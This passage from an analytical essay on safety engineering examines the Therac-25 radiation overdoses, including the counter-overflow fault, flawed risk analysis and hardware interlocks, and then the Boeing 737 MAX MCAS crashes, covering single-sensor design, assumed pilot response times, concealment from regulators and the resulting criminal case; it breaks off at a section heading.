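After the second Tyler overdose, in April 1986, AECL could finally reproduce a fault, the race condition triggered by quick editing. On 15 April it wrote to hospitals, telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and hold its contacts open with electrical tape. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard and implied that operators' inconvenience outweighed the need to disable the key. AECL promptly sent a new notice, and hospitals kept using the machine. Gordon Symonds, a physicist at the Canadian regulator, explained to Rose that telling a hospital to stop using the machine meant telling a patient "you can't have your treatment."

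The tape blocked the keystrokes that had led to Cox's and Verdon Kidd's overdoses. AECL's quality control manager testified that a "cursor up" problem, involving the same key, had appeared at Kennestone and another clinic early in 1985 and again that summer, and that both times the company thought it had fixed the software. Nobody can now establish whether those problems were related to the Tyler accidents, but they were a reason to doubt AECL when it said it had fixed something.

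### The counter that returned to zero

On Saturday 17 January 1987, a man came to Yakima to receive 86 rads. He was to have two film exposures of 4 and 3 rads to check his position, then an X-ray treatment of 79 rads. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and used a hand control to turn the turntable to the mirror position and check the beam's aim. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. The console showed that the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on.

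The console displayed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The machine paused again and displayed the word "flatness". The operator heard the patient say something over the intercom, could not understand it, and went into the room. The patient described a burning sensation in his chest. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the film exposures. AECL later measured 4,000 to 5,000 rads per attempt under these conditions. Four days after the accident, the burn developed stripes like those on the woman's hip a year earlier.

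AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the failure. They checked the hardware for a week before they looked for the cause in the software. There they found a mistake in the check that should have stopped the beam from coming on in this position. According to Leveson and Turner, the check worked like this:

1. Once the operator has entered the prescription, a set-up routine runs again and again while it waits for the rest of the machine. It may run several hundred times before one treatment.
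2. On each pass, the routine adds one to a variable called Class3. Any value except zero means that the turntable still needs checking.
3. A separate housekeeping task reads Class3. If the value is not zero, the task checks the turntable and records a fault when the position is wrong. If the value is zero, the task skips the check.
4. When the set-up routine finds no fault on record, it lets the treatment go ahead.

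Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to 0, so the housekeeping task skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the beam could come on while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The electron beam then reached the patient with no target in its path and no scanning magnets to spread it, scattered only by a steel mirror.

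Leveson and Turner classify this fault as a type of race condition, but a 2013 handout for computer science students at NYU reduces it to a single loop to show that having two tasks was not the real problem. The handout is more convincing about the cause. The programmer needed a value that was never zero, and produced it by counting. AECL corrected this by storing the same non-zero number on every pass.

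### Why the fault was so hard to find

Suppose the "set" command is equally likely to fall on any pass. Then each time an operator gives it with the turntable in the mirror position, the chance that the software skips the check is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. The chance that n such commands cause no accident is (255/256)ⁿ.

| "Set" commands given | Chance that none goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
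| 100 | 68% |
| 256 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

Each attempt at the command had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the failure, so investigators who repeated the operator's actions once after an accident would almost certainly have seen the machine work properly. Even a tester who knew exactly which command to try, and tried it 100 times, would probably have concluded that the machine was safe. A tester would have needed 766 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

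The chance of an overdose per treatment must have been much lower than 1 in 256. Rose reports that the Kennestone machine alone had given 20,000 irradiations before the first known accident. At 1 in 256, about 78 would have been overdoses. Presumably operators seldom gave the command in circumstances where the skipped check mattered. *Medical Devices* calls the software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and says AECL therefore assumed it was safe. But a low failure rate does not limit the harm from each failure. One failure in 20,000 is twenty times better than the 99.9% that a web service might promise its customers, yet a single Therac-25 failure could deliver about a hundred times the prescribed dose.

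The counter may also explain earlier injuries. After a call with AECL in January 1987, Ed Miller of the FDA noted that the same situation had probably occurred at Hamilton and that the work on the switches had not really solved the problem. Rose states as fact that the counter caused the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents. Leveson and Turner treat the link with Hamilton as speculation, and say that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused the Hamilton, Kennestone and first Yakima accidents. The Hamilton clinic did not reopen the case and conclude that there had been an overdose until February 1987, according to the *Major event time line* published with their article. A turntable interlock independent of the computer would have blocked the beam at Yakima in January 1987, sixteen months after the consultant recommended an independent sensor.

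### What the risk figures left out

AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it, each with a probability. Besides the figure of 10⁻¹¹ for a wrong energy, it gave "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, again without justification. The analysis left out programming errors. It assumed that software does not wear out and that computer errors come only from faulty components, stray particles or electrical noise, all of which can make even a correct program go wrong. Twice in three weeks at Tyler, the program set the beam for one mode and the turntable for the other, and nobody found a faulty component.

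Leveson and Turner could only guess where the five orders of magnitude came from. A switch of this kind typically fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have multiplied that by the chance that the other safeguards fail too. If an accident now requires one more independent failure, the part of the risk that comes from the switches does fall by a factor of 100,000. But the total risk is the sum of a hardware part, h, and a software part, s:

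risk before the repair = h + s

risk after the repair = h/100,000 + s

The repair would halve the total risk if the hardware and software risks were equal, and would remove about 9% of it if the software risk were ten times the hardware risk. The claim made to hospitals holds only if the software risk is practically zero, and the company had left that risk out of its 1983 analysis.

*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, reports that AECL did a new analysis after the accidents and assigned every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on how the software had performed so far. For a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is one such event every five years, or about two a year across the eleven machines. The sidebar objects that one rate cannot fit every kind of software error, just as one rate could not fit everything that can fail in a car. The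 objection is fair, but the new rate was at least high enough to make a design that relied on software alone look dangerous.

The analysis was useful mainly because it traced which failures could reach the patient. It called for ten hardware changes. An outside consultant read the code that scanned the beam and selected its energy, and found no path that would cause a failure. But the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence in it, so AECL decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions. AECL expected to finish the hardware work by mid-1989, almost two years after hospitals had resumed routine treatment.

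### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-25 reused some software routines from the Therac-20, an older machine that AECL had built with a French partner, CGR. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. At first he could not reproduce it. Then he noticed that a long-standing problem with blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers returned whenever a new class of students began training on the machine. It sometimes happened three times a week, then disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same data-entry fault that had led to the overdoses of two patients at Tyler.

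The Therac-20's software had the same fault as the Therac-25's, but the Therac-20 also had circuits, separate from the computer, that monitored the scanning of the electron beam. When the fault occurred, these circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 had no such independent protection, so comparing the two machines comes close to a controlled experiment. It shows that the software fault was not enough by itself to kill anyone, and that hardware can protect patients from a software fault nobody knows about. The designers of the circuits did not have to foresee quick editing or understand the program, because the circuits only had to keep the beam off when nothing was spreading it.

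We cannot estimate from this comparison how much safer the Therac-20 was, because the machines differed in other ways, including their maximum energy, and nobody counted how often operators triggered the fault on each. The comparison involves only one fault and one kind of protection. It does not cover the counter that failed at Yakima or show that protective circuits never fail.

It also shows that good protection can hide a fault. The fuses had been blowing ever since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, but nobody traced the cause until Borger learned what to look for from two deaths elsewhere. The circuits limited the harm so well that the fault could remain in the software for years and be carried into a new machine that lacked them. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two machines shared these routines. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property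 of the system in which software runs, so reusing the software does not carry the safety over.

### How the regulator's objections changed the repair

AECL blamed hardware first, kept poor records and told the FDA that no single test plan for the software existed. A competent team with good logs would surely have found the counter sooner, but it would still have needed to know when it had found the last dangerous fault. After months of studying the machine, the FDA did not think it could know that. In February 1987, the director of its radiological products division wrote that he was not convinced there were no other faults that could seriously injure someone. His staff already knew of two more problems. If an operator edited the prescription after typing the command to turn on the beam, some of the editing keys could start the exposure. And if the prescribed dose was very low, the program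 could substitute a stored value without notifying the operator.

The FDA had ordered a corrective action plan after Tyler. AECL's first version, in June 1986, had six items, including a correction for the editing fault, a full stop for every numbered malfunction, and a circuit to shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse instead of three. The FDA agreed with the plan's general direction but asked for a test plan and details of the software, and asked again in October. AECL's next version would have kept the one-key restart for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions, although "H-tilt" was the message the Hamilton operator had repeatedly cleared. In December, the FDA insisted on a full stop for these too, and on rigorous tests after every software change, in case a correction broke something else.

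These were good objections, but while AECL answered them, hospitals went on treating patients with the old software and a taped-down key. The January overdose happened before AECL had installed any version of the plan. A slow, careful repair protects patients only if hospitals stop using the machine until the repair is finished. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the January overdose. That is hard to verify, because the new shut-off circuit relied on signals from the ion chambers, and the turntable had no ion chamber in the mirror position.

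On 10 February 1987, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25. It also called the existing plan insufficient and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Canada's health ministry took similar action, and routine use stopped until August. The users, regulators and manufacturer met in Toronto in March. According to Rose, the hospital physicists resolved there that the machine needed a hardware solution whatever AECL changed in the software. Some had already added their own. At an earlier meeting, AECL had called a safety interlock fitted by the Vancouver clinic redundant, but the other users disagreed.

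The final plan, dated 21 July 1987, corrected both known faults and made 23 other changes to the software. Its main protections are listed below with the faults they cover.

| Change | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Corrections to the editing and counter faults | Those two faults only |
| A full stop after any dose-related interruption, with the whole prescription entered again | Repeat doses, whatever caused the first |
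| A hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse | Any fault that produces a pulse the ion chambers register as too strong |
| No beam with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions | Any fault that leaves the turntable there |
| An interlock tied to the magnet that bends the beam | X-ray mode without the target and cone in place |

Only the correction in the first row required anyone to find a mistake in the program. Such a correction stops one fault from recurring, while the shut-off circuit and the interlocks reduce the harm done each time (h in the formula for expected harm) by faults that nobody has discovered yet.

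The FDA's review of the tests showed how easily even a small correction could go wrong. One reviewer found that AECL's results appeared to prove that the repair for the editing fault did not work. The quality assurance manager could not explain this at first, then reported that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that the repair did work. Leveson and Turner also quote Miller, who concluded in 1987 that he could not say with certainty that every software problem affecting the dose was gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

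### What happened afterwards

That autumn, Yakima physicist David Judd and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident with the corrected machine. They aimed the beam at hard plastic, disconnected the safety mechanisms one at a time, reactivated the cursor key and loaded the old software. Rose reports that a monitor measuring the dose in each pulse still shut the machine down. This is the best single piece of evidence for the hardware, because the monitor worked even with the known faults restored. It may not apply to every Therac-25, because Leveson and Turner describe Yakima's monitor as having its own fixed ion chamber, which the plan made optional for other clinics.

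Rose found no further accidents up to 1994, and Huff (2003) also writes that none were reported from the refitted machines. The Tyler hospital had refused to use its machine again and returned it for a refund. Before the changes, there were six known overdoses in about four years of clinical use. At that rate, about ten more would have followed by mid-1994, and the chance of seeing none by luck would be less than one in 20,000. Some injuries may have gone unreported, since a US government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. But by then the staff at these clinics knew what an overdose looked like, and they are unlikely to have missed or concealed ten of them.

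Overdoses continued on other equipment. Saltzer's teaching notes (1996, updated 2002) describe a 2001 case in Panama in which 28 patients received overdoses from a cobalt therapy machine and five died. Leveson wrote in 2017 that accidents of this type were still happening, and that many had occurred since a 2010 newspaper series described several. She gives no rate, so radiotherapy may still have become safer per treatment. She adds that in some of the later accidents, operators could not see or respond to the error messages and were then blamed.

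## How the 737 MAX relied on pilots to recover from one failed sensor

The 737 MAX could not be relied on to recover in time from a failed sensor. Its safety depended on pilots recognising that MCAS was malfunctioning and responding within about four seconds, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On each of three flights in 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. One crew landed safely with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The other two flights crashed, killing everyone on board.

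### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the existing 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low, and the previous model's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure based on an 18-month investigation.

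The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The pilot then needs to lower the nose, but the new engines tended to push it up further. Test pilots also felt the control column slacken during a wind-up turn, a steep high-speed manoeuvre that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to check that the force on the column changes smoothly. When adding small metal vanes to the wings did not solve the problem, Boeing chose software.

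A pilot raises the nose by pulling the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel on the back edge of the horizontal stabilizer. Holding the column for long is tiring, so the pilot also trims the aircraft, using switches on the control wheel to tilt the whole stabilizer until the aircraft flies steadily without the pilot holding the column. MCAS also tilted the stabilizer, to push the nose down. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, and if it tilts far enough, a pilot pulling the column as hard as possible cannot keep the nose up.

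### How MCAS gained power

In its original design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load that presses people into their seats in a tight turn) were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so they must move further to do the same job. On 30 March 2016 the leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time, more than four times as far as before.

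MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor per flight, both before and after the redesign. The aircraft has two, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS alternated between them from one flight to the next. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The redesign removed the G-force condition, because an aircraft that slows towards a stall does not produce high G-forces. That condition had worked like an interlock, and without it a false reading from one failed sensor could start MCAS by itself in ordinary flight.

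Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The House Committee compared the two versions.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited, so easier to counteract | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
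| How pilots turn it off | Pull back on the column | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, because the tanker is a different aircraft and nobody has shown that its MCAS would have survived the same failures in service. But it does show that someone at Boeing could have thought of these safeguards.

### From one false reading to a dive

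The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations and described the software's logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). With a sensor stuck at a falsely high reading, the failure developed as follows:

1. As the aircraft takes off, the false reading sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The same reading distorts the captain's airspeed and altitude, which no longer match the first officer's.
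2. The pilots retract the flaps, the panels that give the wing extra lift for takeoff. MCAS can act only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and both are now true.
3. MCAS finds the angle of attack above its threshold and tilts the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds.
4. The pilot feels the nose drop, pulls the column and presses the trim switches. This interrupts MCAS and tilts the stabilizer back towards where it was.
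5. The pilot releases the switches. Five seconds later, if the reading is still high, MCAS gives a new nose-down command.
6. The new command starts from wherever the stabilizer then stands. If the pilot has not fully undone the previous movement, the aircraft ends up further out of trim than before.

In a real approach to a stall, MCAS would return the stabilizer to its original position once the angle of attack fell. A stuck sensor never shows a lower angle, so MCAS never undid its movement. Pressing the trim switches was the right response, but it also reset MCAS, which could then activate again.

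A simple calculation shows why partial corrections were dangerous. Suppose that MCAS moves the stabilizer by d degrees each time and the pilot reverses a fraction r of the movement. After n cycles the stabilizer is out of position by

n × d × (1 − r).

If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilot reverses 80% of each movement, the error grows by half a degree per cycle. After five cycles the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position, as if MCAS had acted once and the pilot had done nothing. The pilot could avoid this by reversing every movement completely for the rest of the flight or by cutting the power to the trim motor.

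### The assumption of a four-second response

Aircraft manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it may reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload but is not expected to kill anyone. Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous" in the more extreme conditions of a wind-up turn. Neither rating led Boeing to require a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, because under FAA guidance no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

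The "major" rating depended on how pilots responded. Boeing told the NTSB that, in line with FAA guidance, it had assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, trim the aircraft at once and follow a memorised procedure, without exceptional skill or strength. It expected them to treat a malfunctioning MCAS as a runaway stabilizer, a long-known fault in which the trim motor keeps running. The remedy is to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot, flip two cutout switches that disconnect the motor, then trim with a hand wheel.

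The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete this procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, later looked for studies that supported the guidance and found none. It noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

Boeing's own simulator testing gave it reason to doubt the figure. In November 2012, two of its pilots responded to a runaway stabilizer during a simulated wind-up turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer then asked the pilots whether training would make people respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume some would not and rate the failure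 as catastrophic. Boeing kept the lower rating. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

One test pilot in a simulator needed more than ten seconds to respond, so Boeing had good reason to test ordinary crews under realistic conditions before relying on a four-second response. Test pilots are unusually skilled, and those in a simulator session about failures know that something is likely to go wrong. However, this was a single slow response in a steep turn, so it does not show how often airline pilots would fail after an ordinary takeoff.

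Boeing's simulator test of an MCAS malfunction was easier than the real failure. Boeing moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the malfunction. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop, but they got no stick shaker warning of a stall and their instruments did not disagree about speed and height. The NTSB concluded that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had considered how these simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' choice of procedure. When Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, its pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

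A moving trim wheel was a less obvious warning than Boeing assumed, because an older program on the 737, the speed trim system, also turns the wheel by itself in normal flight. Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might see it turning the wheel and mistake it for ordinary speed trim.

### The engineers who asked about a faulty sensor

The pilots were meant to take over from MCAS, like the spare module in Jim Gray's computers, but MCAS did not shut down when its sensor failed. A fail-fast version would have compared the two sensors and shut itself down when they disagreed. In June 2016 one Boeing engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and another wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately".

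After a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up badly out of trim. Something close to this happened on Lion Air flight 610. Boeing staff held a review on 22 June and decided that a false sensor reading did not require a redesign, because other systems would also be reacting to the failure and MCAS's reaction would be small in comparison. They did not expect those other reactions to distract the crew.

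Boeing later told the House Committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor, and had judged that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques. They therefore foresaw the failure and deliberately relied on the crew to recover from it. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, had approved the design without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

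The FAA already knew that angle-of-attack sensors were fragile. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. These reports show that airlines should expect occasional sensor failures, but they don't give a failure rate because they cover many types of aircraft and include routine adjustments.

### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that mechanics had just installed. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued throughout the flight.

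After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and this happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor, then restored it to see whether the problem had gone, but it returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that the crew had cut the motor's power on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat.

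So pilots who had never heard of MCAS could still recover. But the crew did so only after several activations, and they needed a third pilot, who had no controls to handle and could watch the other two. Airlines do not normally carry a third pilot on such a flight.

The recovery also gave the next crew little warning. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. The continuous stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer procedure were missing from the log. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, links this omission to the failure to correct the fault. Mechanics worked on the reported symptoms and released the aircraft for its next flight with the same faulty sensor.

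### Lion Air flight 610

A different crew took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October. The left sensor still read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker started again. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, because the two sets of instruments showed different values.

MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, although they could not have known why the problem had stopped. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

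The crew countered each command with the electric trim switches, but towards the end they did so only partly. They never used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots recovered many times in a narrow sense by correcting MCAS, but each correction lasted only five seconds after they released the switches. To survive, they had to stop MCAS permanently while the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments pointed to other problems.

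### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive telling pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure if a false sensor reading caused repeated nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack reading soon jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right.

After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement, and MCAS acted again about five seconds after he stopped trimming. He reversed all of the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the procedure required.

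Disconnecting the stabilizer's electric motor stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer pushing the nose down. The pilots had to keep pulling the column to hold the aircraft level, and they could trim only by hand. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried this and said it was not working.

The hand wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. When pilots pull back on the column to counter a stabilizer set nose-down, the air forces on the tail load the screw and make the wheel stiff. With the controls in a given position, this load rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. At 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, the load is about 85% higher than at 250 knots. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying faster than 340 knots. Pilots can ease the load by letting the column go forward for a moment, but the aircraft then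 descends, and the crew were too low to do this safely for long.

About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric nose-up trim commands. These indicate that someone had turned the trim motor back on, presumably because the pilots could not move the trim wheel by hand. The commands were too short to restore the trim, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff.

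This crew could not complete the procedure in time, although starting it took only seconds. In its safety case, Boeing assumed that the emergency would end when the pilots flipped the cutout switches. Flipping them prevented further MCAS commands, but the pilots also had to undo the movements MCAS had already made to return the aircraft to a safe state.

### Whether the pilots and mechanics were to blame

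Some investigators thought criticism of Boeing had obscured other people's mistakes. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by a false sensor reading and described the result as unrecoverable. In its published comments, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. It criticised their limited use of the electric trim and failure to reduce engine power. France's accident investigation bureau also thought the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated.

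The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault from the aircraft's production, whereas the NTSB thought a bird had most likely struck the sensor's vane. Either side could have been biased, because the Ethiopian state owned the airline and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. France had no role in certifying it, so the French comments make the criticism of the crew somewhat more credible.

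That criticism is probably right. The electric trim worked before the pilots used the cutout switches, and holding the trim switch longer would have left the stabilizer in a better position. Less engine power would have made the hand wheel easier to turn. The crew could have done both, so "unrecoverable" describes the last few seconds better than the whole flight.

Several parties shared the blame for the Lion Air crash. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and mechanics in Bali did not catch the error when they installed it. Investigators found weaknesses in how the pilots handled the aircraft, used checklists and communicated, some of which instructors had noticed during earlier training. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators also found that the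 airline should have grounded the aircraft after the faults on earlier flights, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

Even so, four seconds was not a reasonable assumption. A safety assessment has to cover the people who will actually fly and maintain the aircraft, including less able pilots and mechanics who sometimes install bad parts. In 2019, three years before it criticised the Ethiopian crew, the NTSB wrote that designers should limit the consequences of any human error. The two positions are consistent, because a better crew might have saved flight 302 but the design should not have depended on having one.

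Three flights are too few to measure how often pilots would recover, but enough to rule out some optimistic estimates. Suppose each crew had the same independent chance of landing safely.

| Chance that a crew recovers | Chance of two or more crashes in three flights |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |

If crews could recover 99% of the time, an outcome this bad would occur about three times in 10,000. This calculation is rough because the two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft, and because flights on which the crew recovered are less likely to have been reported. Still, this record makes it very hard to believe that crews would have recovered nearly every time.

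### What Boeing kept from pilots and regulators

An important aim of the 737 MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training, which would have cost airlines more than computer-based lessons and made the aircraft less attractive to them. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, if the company presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

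On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the programme's leaders met to approve the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. He told the agency that MCAS operated far outside normal flight conditions. The FAA official who agreed did not know MCAS had been redesigned, and the House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the aircraft.

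Too much detail can make a manual less useful in an emergency, and the crew on 28 October managed without knowing about MCAS. But the safety assessment relied on pilots recognising the failure within seconds, and Boeing then removed the information most likely to help them do so. For example, a pilot who knew that MCAS stopped working with the flaps extended would have understood why the nose-down commands on flight 610 stopped for two minutes.

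Pilots also lacked an alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and postponed the fix to a later software update. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee that its employees had mentioned the system by name to regulators and airlines over many years, had called it new, and had repeatedly explained that it would also work at low speed. FAA staff saw the expanded version during test flights. The international review panel agreed that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but found that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, which made it hard for anyone to understand the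 system as a whole. Some certification documents still described the earlier version.

The FAA contributed to this by delegating much of the certification work to Boeing, including 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans by November 2016. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. This suggests a weakness in the rules, since a manufacturer could apparently withhold a catastrophic simulator result because no regulation specifically required it to share one.

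### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility the same day in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain terms for three years. The agreement included $500 million for the victims' families. Prosecutors also charged the former chief technical pilot with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

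The families, who had not been told about the negotiations, challenged the agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*, the trial court held in October 2022 that relatives of the people who died could count as representatives of crime victims. Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023. The judge found that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted but said he could not change the agreement.

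Two days before the agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. A lawyer for the families argues on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that this exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms that December.

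In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures, and a judge dismissed the charge on 6 November (Fortune, 2025). The families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately this time, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. In May it refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

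Pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS does not fully explain the crashes in engineering terms. The Ethiopian pilots had access to guidance about repeated nose-down trim and used the right switches, but still could not trim the aircraft by hand. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to this unfamiliarity, an explanation that fits a charge about misleading the FAA.

Boeing itself has never stood trial on the charge, and prosecutors may bring it again if the company breaks the 2025 agreement. In September 2026, payments from a second compensation fund, worth $444.5 million, were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Divided equally among the estates of the 346 people who died, the fund comes to about $1.28 million each.

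## The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying while its software was corrected

Boeing and the FAA understood within about three weeks how MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash, but they had not corrected it when the same failure caused a second crash 132 days after the first. AECL had failed to repair the Therac-25 effectively because it had trouble finding the causes of the overdoses. Boeing's diagnosis was essentially right, but its repair took too long.

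Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing corrected its software. The FAA allowed this because it expected 99 out of 100 crews to handle another malfunction, but it had almost no evidence for that figure.

### A directive that did not mention MCAS

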